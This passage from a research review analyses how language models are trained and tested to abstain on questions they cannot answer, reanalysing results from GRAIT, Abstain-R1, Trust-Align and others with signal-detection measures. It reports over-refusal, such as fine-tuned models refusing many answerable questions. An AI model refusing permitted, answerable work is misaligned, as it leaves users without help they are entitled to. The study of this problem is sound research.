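| Gemini 3 Flash → 3.1 Pro | 1.49 → 2.06 | −0.85 → −0.56 | 39.7% → 59.5% |

DeepSeek's new model mainly moved its threshold towards acting, which lowered its paired accuracy. The same kind of shift probably hid part of GPT-5.5's gain in discrimination. Gemini discriminated better and acted less readily. However, the Gemini models compared, Flash and Pro, differ in tier as well as version, so the gain may not come from the change of generation.

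Paired accuracy therefore rules out blanket refusal but still depends on the threshold. In a prompting experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro received one added sentence saying that it could decline or ask a question if it couldn't complete a request correctly. Its *d′* stayed almost the same, at 1.35, but *c* moved from −0.76 to −0.38 and paired accuracy rose from 36.9% to 47.8%. The same sentence lowered Claude Opus 4.7's paired accuracy from 59.1% to 55.5%, because Claude's threshold had been close to neutral and the prompt made it too cautious. A longer, stricter instruction also raised DeepSeek's *d′*, to 1.80, but its wording drew on the benchmark's eight kinds of change.

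*AgentAbstain* compares finished models and doesn't test abstention training. An evaluator could adapt its design to do so by training a model on some kinds of change, testing it on the others, and comparing its results with those of the original model on the same pairs. This baseline is necessary because some kinds of change are harder to detect than others, even though the tasks within each pair are nearly the same. Average paired accuracy was 67% when a necessary tool was missing and 28% when sources conflicted. A model trained on the first kind would probably score lower on the second even if its training had transferred.

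### Pairs for missing knowledge

Removing one fact from a model's memory is hard, but removing it from a supplied text has a similar effect. Wen and colleagues list several datasets with questions that lack an answer, including MuSiQue, which removes the paragraphs needed for one step of a multi-step question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) copies answerable maths and science problems and deletes everything before the final question in each copy. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deletes only one example from a linguistic puzzle, so each unsolvable puzzle has an almost identical solvable version.

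A paired dataset is only useful if the evaluator scores both the answerable and the unanswerable versions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Their main measure was 1 − *F*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. To tell whether the models had a lower threshold for answering or were worse at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones, an evaluator would also need refusal rates on the answerable versions.

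To test knowledge stored in the model, an evaluator can replace a familiar name in a question with an invented one. Wagner (2026) asked the same kinds of factual question about prominent real countries and about countries that don't exist (*Two Axes of LLM Abstention*). This comes close to a paired test of missing knowledge, but a model may abstain because the name is unfamiliar, even if it is poor at detecting gaps in its knowledge.

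### How far a learned refusal spreads

In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) made a model refuse questions about one concept, such as rivers, and then measured how it responded to questions about related concepts. Their benchmark, SELECT, has 394 harmless concepts from YAGO, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific. *Generalisation* is the share of questions about narrower concepts, such as the Nile, that the model refuses. *Specificity* is the share of questions about sibling and broader concepts, such as oceans or bodies of water, that it answers.

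A model that refuses everything has perfect generalisation and no specificity. If the model should refuse the narrower concepts, generalisation is 1 − *F* and specificity is *H*, so *J* is their sum minus 1. These are the results for Gemma-2 9B, with *J* calculated from the published rates.

| Technique | Generalisation | Specificity | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 50.2% | 91.6% | 0.42 |
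| Instruction with worked examples | 64.9% | 81.3% | 0.46 |
| Steering the model's activations | 63.3% | 84.2% | 0.48 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.8% | 58.9% | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 30.4% | 90.0% | 0.20 |

Judged by generalisation alone, supervised fine-tuning spreads refusal much further than an instruction does. But the fine-tuned model also refused 41% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 8% under the instruction, and *J* is about the same for both. Most of fine-tuning's apparent advantage comes from refusing more often. The fine-tuning data also included questions about narrower concepts, so this wasn't a pure test of whether refusal spreads by itself.

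The two scores can also move in opposite directions. SELECT includes 156 combined topics, such as drinking alcohol in parks. Averaged over the four fine-tuned models, generalisation rose from 79% for single concepts to 90% for combined ones, while specificity fell from 69% to 48%. *J* therefore fell from 0.49 to 0.38, although generalisation alone would have suggested better transfer.

SELECT tests whether a model refuses a chosen topic, regardless of what it knows about that topic, so even a perfect score would not be evidence of self-knowledge. But its design could also be used to test abstention training. An evaluator could train a model to abstain in an area where it knows little, then test it on narrower areas where it also knows little and on neighbouring areas that it knows well.

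### Easy questions and wording checks

Any out-of-domain test should include easy questions from the new subject, such as those the model answered correctly in 20 out of 20 attempts before abstention training. The trained model should refuse almost none of them, unless training has damaged its answers, which the evaluator can check by forcing it to answer. If it refuses them much more often than equally easy in-domain questions, the unfamiliar subject is probably the reason. If it refuses none out of 300, its true refusal rate on such questions is probably below 1%. It could still be too cautious on questions of middling difficulty, so the easy set can't replace the difficulty bands.

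Unanswerable questions alone can't distinguish genuine abstention from blanket refusal. The system in *MARO* that refused all ten unanswerable questions also refused 18 of the 90 answerable ones in the same run. In about half of such mistaken refusals, it had already retrieved evidence that supported an answer. Its strict instruction to refuse probably caused the refusals in that half.

The second control checks whether the wording alone reveals which questions are unanswerable. Wagner trained a simple classifier that used only the words in each question. On SelfAware, where answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, it separated them with an AUROC of 0.87. A model trained to abstain could therefore do well on SelfAware by recognizing speculative or philosophical language. On CREPE, a set of questions from Reddit users, some of which rest on a false assumption, the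 classifier reached only 0.59.

Classifiers that used the models' internal activations reached 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware but only 0.69 to 0.73 on CREPE. Much of the SelfAware score was probably due to wording or other features of that dataset. The remaining signal partly carried over, as classifiers trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE.

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) also found that an ordinary classifier depended heavily on its training dataset. Its ability to catch unanswerable questions fell by 30.2% on average on unseen datasets, compared with 7.4% for a method that uses a single direction in the model's activations. On a score that also counts answerable questions, the single-direction method scored 1.8% to 11.9% higher on three unseen datasets, but the classifier scored 8.4% to 12.2% higher on MuSiQue.

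Paired questions need a wording check too. Deleting a passage makes a question shorter, so a model could learn to refuse short questions. The evaluator should train the word classifier on some pairs and test it on others, keeping both halves of each pair together. An AUROC near 0.5 means this classifier found no useful clue in the wording, though a more capable one might. In a similar check that Dong and colleagues ran on FLIPACT, a text-only classifier did no better than chance on new situations with unfamiliar tools.

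### Matched sets and real use

One objection to all of these designs is that users don't ask questions in matched bands or pairs. Vasisht and colleagues acknowledge that SELECT's questions, which GPT-4o wrote, may not resemble real queries. In *AgentAbstain*, only the agent can change the environment, whereas real agents share their systems with other people and programs. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of refusals in bias tests, cautions that refusal rates on its purpose-built datasets don't estimate rates in deployment.

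One reply is that matched tests and realistic tests measure different things. A developer needs real questions in their usual proportions to estimate how often users will get a refusal. But testing whether training improved a model's ability to recognize gaps in its knowledge requires holding difficulty fixed, even if the resulting mix of questions is unlike what users ask.

That answers the objection about refusal rates well, but artificial questions can also change how well a model appears to discriminate. In Wagner's country test, Gemma 2 2B's confidence separated real countries from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.90. On CREPE, where the task was to detect false assumptions in real users' questions, its AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance. The two tests involve different kinds of unanswerable question, so artificial wording doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is a good reason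 to reweight real out-of-domain questions where possible, since reweighting changes how much each question counts but not the question itself.

The same banded results can serve both purposes. In the invented example, the model refused 30% of easy law questions, 60% of middling ones and 80% of hard ones. Weighting those rates by the history mix gives the matched refusal rate of 49%. If 70% of users' real law questions were easy, 20% middling and 10% hard, the model would refuse 41% of them. That forecast assumes that real questions in each band resemble the test questions in wording and everything else that affects refusal.

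## What out-of-domain tests of trained abstention show

A model may be unable to answer a question because it lacks a fact that some people know, such as where a minor singer was born, or because the question omits a premise that anyone would need, such as the price per minute of a phone call. Researchers test both cases as abstention, but the two require different abilities. A careful reader can detect a missing price from the wording alone, whereas detecting a missing fact requires judging one's own memory. Success on questions with missing premises is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

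R-Tuning and CRaFT deal with missing knowledge, and their out-of-domain results are mixed. R-Tuning's *J* for LLaMA-7B fell from 0.65 to 0.36 in new ParaRel domains, and CRaFT left Llama 3 with almost no discrimination on Natural Questions. Several newer methods deal mainly with missing information. In tests of those methods, *H* is the answer rate on answerable questions and *F* is the rate on unanswerable ones. Some of the refusals that lower *H* are sensible, because the model might have gotten those answerable questions wrong.

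### GRAIT and missing knowledge

In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 with replacement refusals on the same pairs of datasets as CRaFT, but chose the training examples differently. For each question the model had got wrong, they calculated a gradient, the direction in which training on a refusal would push the model's weights. They kept the questions whose gradients were most typical of the group, and gave more weight to those that would teach the model to refuse unknown questions without teaching it to refuse known ones. For the examples with answers, they used only the questions the model got right most reliably.

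The paper gives the shares of right and wrong answers, from which coverage and selective accuracy follow. These are the out-of-domain results.

| Test and model | Accuracy when answering everything | Refusal prompt: coverage, selective accuracy | GRAIT: coverage, selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 | 53.9% | 80.1%, 55.4% | 81.7%, 67.6% |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 | 80.6% | 79.7%, 81.9% | 78.9%, 89.0% |
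| Natural Questions, Llama 2 | 28.9% | 54.6%, 36.3% | 70.5%, 29.5% |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3 | 40.3% | 69.7%, 44.6% | 60.7%, 36.1% |

On ARC-Challenge, GRAIT and the refusal prompt answered almost the same share of questions, but GRAIT's selective accuracy was 12 points higher for Llama 2 and 7 points higher for Llama 3. A stricter threshold can't produce that gain. Better answers can't explain much of it either, because ordinary fine-tuning without refusals changed each model's accuracy by at most a point. The trained models must have been better at choosing which questions to refuse.

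The trained models also kept most of their in-domain discrimination. If the untrained model's accuracy is taken as the share of questions it knows, *J* fell from 0.46 on MMLU to 0.45 on ARC-Challenge for Llama 2, and from 0.55 to 0.42 for Llama 3. But the two tests are similar, since both are multiple-choice exams and MMLU includes school science. The refusal prompt is also a weak baseline, with a *J* of only 0.05 for Llama 2 and 0.07 for Llama 3. Zhu and colleagues did not include the untrained models' answer probabilities as a baseline, and using those to choose which questions to answer might have worked just as well.

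GRAIT's advantage over standard replacement training is smaller than its scores suggest. For Llama 3 on ARC-Challenge, the Truthful Helpfulness Score was 12.2 with standard training and 34.3 with GRAIT, but *d′* was 1.20 and 1.26, a difference too small to mean much. GRAIT mainly moved the model to a refusal threshold that was better for this score, so it refused 21% of the questions instead of 4%.

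On Natural Questions, Llama 2 trained with Zhu and colleagues' method was right on 29.5% of the questions it answered, hardly more than the 28.9% it would have got by answering everything. Its Truthful Helpfulness Score was zero, the same as random refusal, and Llama 3 scored worse, at −4.4. The refusal prompt beat the method on this dataset for both models, with scores of 5.6 and 5.0, although Zhu and colleagues write that their method is consistently superior out-of-domain.

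As with the earlier Llama 3 results, damage to the model's answers could be hiding some ability to tell which questions it should abstain on. Without a forced-answer test, the published figures can't rule out blanket refusal here.

The results for GeoDe, An and colleagues' method, leave a similar doubt. In the test with supplied passages, a little over half of its refusals fell on questions the original model had failed. That share indicates selective refusal only if the original model failed a smaller share of the whole test.

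### Training on one unanswerable question

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used a single maths problem to train models to notice missing premises. The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The price drops after 16 minutes, but the opening price is missing.

The method aims to make a model behave as if it had been instructed when to abstain, even without the instruction. It uses two copies of the same model. One stays fixed and receives the problem with a two-sentence instruction to answer if the given information is enough and abstain if it isn't. The other receives only the problem and writes 32 attempts. At each point in those attempts, training moves its word probabilities towards those the instructed copy would give for the same text. Training consists of ten such updates and uses no correct answers and no label marking the problem as unanswerable.

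Li and Gu tested the effect of training on one problem using 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions. Some were maths problems similar to the training problem, and the rest covered other maths, history and graduate-level science. For comparison, they also trained on a mix of 1,120 answerable and unanswerable problems. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the published rates for Qwen3-4B, with the usual correction for rates of 0 or 1.

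| Qwen3-4B | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained, answerable | Right, answerable | *J* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.47 | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| Untrained, with the instruction | 74.8% | 0.6% | 90.3% | 0.74 | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 0.9% | 90.0% | 0.76 | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 3.2% | 87.1% | 0.83 | 2.9 | −0.4 |

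The trained model abstained on 348 of the 404 unanswerable questions but only 11 of the 340 answerable ones, which is clearly not blanket refusal. It abstained on 46 more unanswerable questions than the untrained model did when given the instruction, and it mistakenly refused nine more answerable ones.

But the table shows no sign of better discrimination. *J* rises from row to row while *d′* stays about the same, as expected if training moved only the threshold. The *d′* values are imprecise because they depend on few mistaken refusals, and a handful more or fewer would change them by several tenths. Still, a moved threshold is enough to explain the results. The untrained model answered far too readily, and training brought its threshold closer to neutral.

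The larger Qwen3-8B gives no stronger evidence. With the instruction, it abstained on 78.7% of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones. Training raised those rates to 85.9% and 2.6%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B abstained on more of the unanswerable questions with the instruction (69.6%) than after training (64.1%).

Li and Gu's explanation is also that training changed when the model commits to an answer, not whether it detects a missing premise. They trained simple classifiers on the untrained model's activations to separate answerable from unanswerable maths problems. These classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.957 on the untrained model and 0.955 on the trained model.

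The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Another language model read Qwen3-4B's reasoning on the 404 unanswerable questions, without seeing its final answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B identified the problem in its reasoning in 316 cases but answered anyway in 135 of them. After training, it identified the problem in 356 cases and answered anyway in only 16. Most of the improvement came from the model abstaining because of problems it could already identify.

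To test whether the missing price mattered, Li and Gu repeated the training with the price restored. Abstention on unanswerable questions was then 45.8%, about the same as with no training, so ten updates on a payphone problem don't by themselves make a model abstain more. But this control doesn't show whether training without the price made the model less ready to answer in general or better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. With the price restored, both copies of the model would solve the problem in much the same way, leaving little for the training to change. Training on an ordinary, solvable problem about picking apples also raised abstention, to 60.9%, so a missing premise wasn't strictly necessary.

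Each score below is the share of questions in a subject that Qwen3-4B handled correctly, either by giving the right answer or by abstaining when it should. Half the questions in each subject are unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would score 50%.

| Training question | Maths | History | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payphone, price missing | 93.2% | 74.4% | 58.8% |
| Payphone, price given | 65.4% | 52.6% | 35.0% |
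| Which option an unstated rule selected | 90.2% | 78.2% | 71.2% |
| Request to answer "a general question" | 88.7% | 82.1% | 70.0% |

The last training prompt asks for an answer without supplying a question. Training on it worked better than training on the payphone problem in history and science, and the model mistakenly refused only 0.6% of answerable questions. The model therefore probably did not learn anything specific to missing numbers. It may have become more likely to abstain in general, much as the shift in threshold carried over in Dong and colleagues' FLIPACT experiments.

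The model may also have learned to react to wording that refers to something the question never mentioned. The payphone problem refers to "that price" without having mentioned one. A science question in the test asks "What is its oscillation frequency?" without saying what "it" is. AbstentionBench, the source of the out-of-domain questions, often leaves such references when it deletes a question's context. Testing the model on questions that lack a premise but read naturally would help check for this.

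Transfer is hardest to judge in graduate science. After training on the payphone problem, the model abstained on 29 of the 40 unanswerable science questions and answered 18 of the 40 answerable ones correctly. The paper doesn't break down mistaken refusals by subject, but there were only 11 in the whole test, so *H* for science is between 0.73 and 1, and *J* is between 0.45 and 0.73. Over three quarters of the answerable questions are maths, so the mistaken refusal rate could be as high as 28% in science even though it is 3.2% overall. Li and Gu report that longer training increases mistaken refusals on hard science questions.

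In these results, the method also did little to address missing knowledge. The model failed to give a correct answer to 22 answerable science questions, and at most 11 of those failures were refusals, so it did not abstain in at least half of the cases where it apparently lacked the knowledge or skill to answer.

The payphone problem may also be an unusually good choice. Li and Gu trained six more models, each on a different problem from the top, middle or bottom of a list of 599, ranked by how much the instruction changed the model's word probabilities. Their overall scores ranged from 66.7% to 83.9%, below the 86.6% achieved by training on the payphone problem. The two models trained on problems from the middle of the ranking mistakenly refused more than 6% of answerable questions and caught fewer unanswerable ones than the model trained on the payphone problem.

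### Abstain-R1 on unfamiliar subjects

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to abstain and then explain what is missing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples from several fields, including maths, medicine and reading comprehension. They then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

On an unanswerable problem, the model earned 0.3 points for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying the reason. On an answerable problem, it earned 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and lost 1 point for "I don't know". It could also earn a point for using the required format. The reinforcement learning therefore rewarded abstention when the problem lacked information, but discouraged it when the model recognized a problem as answerable and didn't know how to solve it, since a wrong guess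 scored better than "I don't know".

The main test, Abstain-Test, comes largely from the same source datasets as the training data, so it is mostly in-domain. On this test, the untrained model refused 18.8% of answerable questions and 9.4% of unanswerable ones. After training, the rates were 20.4% and 68.1%, and *J* rose from −0.09 to 0.48. Much of that gain may not require training, because giving the untrained model five worked examples in the prompt raised its *J* to 0.36.

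The gain also varied by subject. *J* rose from 0.02 to 0.68 in maths, but only from −0.01 to 0.20 on world-knowledge questions, where mistaken refusals almost doubled to 39%. Some of those extra refusals were sensible, because wrong answers to answerable world-knowledge questions fell by 12 points, while right answers fell by 5.5.

Liang and colleagues show how the reward can set a model's threshold for refusing. When they removed the penalty for refusing answerable questions, the model refused 36.2% of those questions and 82.4% of the unanswerable ones. *J* was 0.46 without the penalty and 0.48 with it, and *d′* was 1.3 in both cases.

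The out-of-domain test used three sets of multiple-choice questions that did not appear in training. One covers Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. Another comes from MMLU, and the third, PopQA, asks about both famous and obscure people and things. The arrows run from the untrained model to the trained one, and both models received the same prompt, which allowed them to abstain.

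| Test | Refused, answerable | Refused, unanswerable | *J* | Right, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnatic music | 35.4% → 38.9% | 39.7% → 45.5% | 0.04 → 0.07 | 20.1% → 20.4% |
| MMLU | 4.6% → 2.6% | 15.0% → 14.6% | 0.10 → 0.12 | 56.7% → 57.7% |
| PopQA | 8.6% → 12.0% | 35.8% → 60.6% | 0.27 → 0.49 | 77.6% → 77.4% |

On Carnatic music, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by 5.8 points after training, and refusals of answerable ones rose by 3.5. Liang and colleagues interpret the rise in refusals as evidence that the policy transfers beyond the training domains, but the model barely distinguished between the two kinds of question before or after training. Results on MMLU hardly changed.

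The PopQA result is much stronger evidence of transfer. If training had only moved the threshold along a curve with equal widths, the trained model would have answered about 77% of the answerable questions at its new refusal rate on unanswerable ones. It answered 88%. Even on a curve with a slope of 0.6, close to what Cacioli measured for Llama 3, it would have answered only 84%. Refusals of answerable questions rose by 3.4 points, but right answers fell by only 0.2 points, while wrong answers fell by 3.2.

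That is good evidence that the trained model discriminates better than the untrained model does with the same prompt. Liang and colleagues did not report how the untrained model does on PopQA with worked examples, which had helped a lot on Abstain-Test. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning to follow the prompt's rules for abstaining.

On SelfAware, their other out-of-domain test, the refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. This result can't rule out blanket refusal because, like Zhang and colleagues, they did not report results for the dataset's answerable questions.

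### Three fine-tuned models on the Minecraft test

DECLINECRAFT, the Minecraft test described earlier, includes both answerable and unanswerable questions. Thakur and colleagues used it to compare Abstain-R1 and two Trust-Align models with the models they were trained from. Trust-Align trains a model to answer only from retrieved documents and to abstain if they don't contain the answer. For each question, every model received five passages from the game's wiki.

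The table shows the share of answerable questions each model attempted and the share of unanswerable questions on which it responded that it lacked the information. The attempt rates for the two untrained models with the ordinary prompt were calculated from their accuracy on all answerable questions and their accuracy on the ones they attempted.

| Model | Attempted, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | *J* | *d′* |
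|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 97.6% | 35.7% | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6% | 89.3% | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.7% | 57.0% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 42.7% | 89.7% | 0.32 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.9% | 75.7% | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 73.1% | 87.7% | 0.61 | 1.8 |

After Trust-Align, the 3B model's *J* was unchanged and the 7B model's had fallen from 0.53 to 0.32, even though the results on unanswerable questions alone look very good. A stricter threshold explains only part of this. An equal-width curve through each untrained model's results predicts that, at the trained models' abstention rates on unanswerable questions, the 3B model would attempt 64% of answerable questions and the 7B model 74%. The trained models attempted only 44% and 43%. On this test, they had become stricter and probably worse at distinguishing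 answerable from unanswerable questions.

Unlike Trust-Align's training, DECLINECRAFT also accepts answers from memory, so a refusal can follow the training rule and still count as a mistake. Thakur and colleagues caution that their results measure how well the methods carry over to a new setting, not how well they work on the tasks they were built for.

The difference in rules can't account for most of the refusals, though. For 91% of the answerable questions, the five passages included the one the question came from. A model that applied Trust-Align's rule perfectly would therefore have refused at most about 9% of these questions, but the trained models refused 56% and 57%. The new prompt and the unfamiliar subject may have contributed to the rest.

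The answerable questions can also show whether the trained models refused where knowledge was missing, or at least where the untrained model would get the answer wrong with the same passages. The untrained model scored 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B refused and 49.1% on all 700, which implies 56.7% on those the trained model attempted. If half-right answers count as half known, Trust-Align 3B attempted 50% of the questions its untrained version could answer and 37% of those it couldn't. For the 7B model, the figures are 48% and 35%. *J* is 0.13 for both, so their refusals were only weakly related to what the untrained models could answer.

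Abstain-R1 did better. Much of its change from the untrained model's ordinary results comes from its prompt, so the fair comparison is with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct using the same prompt. Compared with that baseline, training raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 12 points and lowered attempts on answerable ones by less than 3. *J* rose by 0.09, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.17 if the two runs' sampling errors are independent.

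A stricter threshold alone probably can't explain this. Abstain-R1 answered slightly fewer questions over the whole test, about 55% compared with about 60% for the untrained model. But it attempted 73% of the answerable questions. At Abstain-R1's abstention rate, the equal-width curve through the untrained model's results predicts 60%, and a curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts 66%.

Under the strict scoring rule, the model may also have gained points simply by replacing some denials with an explicit "I don't know", which Abstain-R1's training rewarded. The published results don't separate denials from attempted answers for the fine-tuned models, so they can't show how much of the 12-point gain came from this.

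Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between attempting and abstaining, not beyond it. Their frontier for that trade-off is the best results among 40 configurations of other models, many of them much larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's abstention rate and attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. The comparison shows that fine-tuning didn't make these small models better than the best available alternatives. It is weaker evidence about whether a model learned anything, because the untrained 3B model started well below the frontier and could improve without reaching it. Abstain-R1 did move closer to the frontier, and a stricter threshold doesn't explain that change, while Trust-Align moved mostly towards refusing.

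### The results side by side

None of these studies withheld the untrained model's least confident answers until its coverage matched the trained model's. The closest comparisons are GRAIT on ARC-Challenge and Abstain-R1 on the Minecraft test, where the prompted baseline happened to have similar coverage to the trained model. In the table, "better discrimination" therefore means better than the same model with a prompt, whereas the standard for genuine transfer is doing better than the model's own confidence could have. This difference could matter because an untrained model's semantic entropy was enough to match TruthRL's selection of questions to refuse.

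| Training | Out-of-domain test | What is missing | *H*, *F* before training | *H*, *F* after training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIT on MMLU, Llama 3 | ARC-Challenge | Knowledge | 0.81, 0.74 | 0.87, 0.45 | Better discrimination, on a similar exam |
| GRAIT on TriviaQA, Llama 3 | Natural Questions | Knowledge | 0.77, 0.65 | 0.54, 0.65 | No visible transfer, but damaged answers may hide some |
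| Payphone problem, Qwen3-4B | Maths, history and science (includes some in-domain maths) | Premises | 0.99, 0.25 | 0.97, 0.14 | Better-placed threshold |
| Abstain-R1 | PopQA | Mixed | 0.91, 0.64 | 0.88, 0.39 | Better discrimination |
| Abstain-R1 | Carnatic music | Mixed | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.61, 0.55 | Almost no discrimination before or after |
| Abstain-R1 | SelfAware | Mixed | unreported, 0.18 | unreported, 0.09 | Can't rule out blanket refusal |
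| Abstain-R1 | Minecraft | Information newer than the sources | 0.76, 0.24 | 0.73, 0.12 | Probably better discrimination, unless only the wording changed |
| Trust-Align 3B | Minecraft | Information newer than the sources | 0.98, 0.64 | 0.44, 0.11 | Much stricter, with no gain in *J* |
| Trust-Align 7B | Minecraft | Information newer than the sources | 0.96, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.10 | Much stricter, with a lower *J* |
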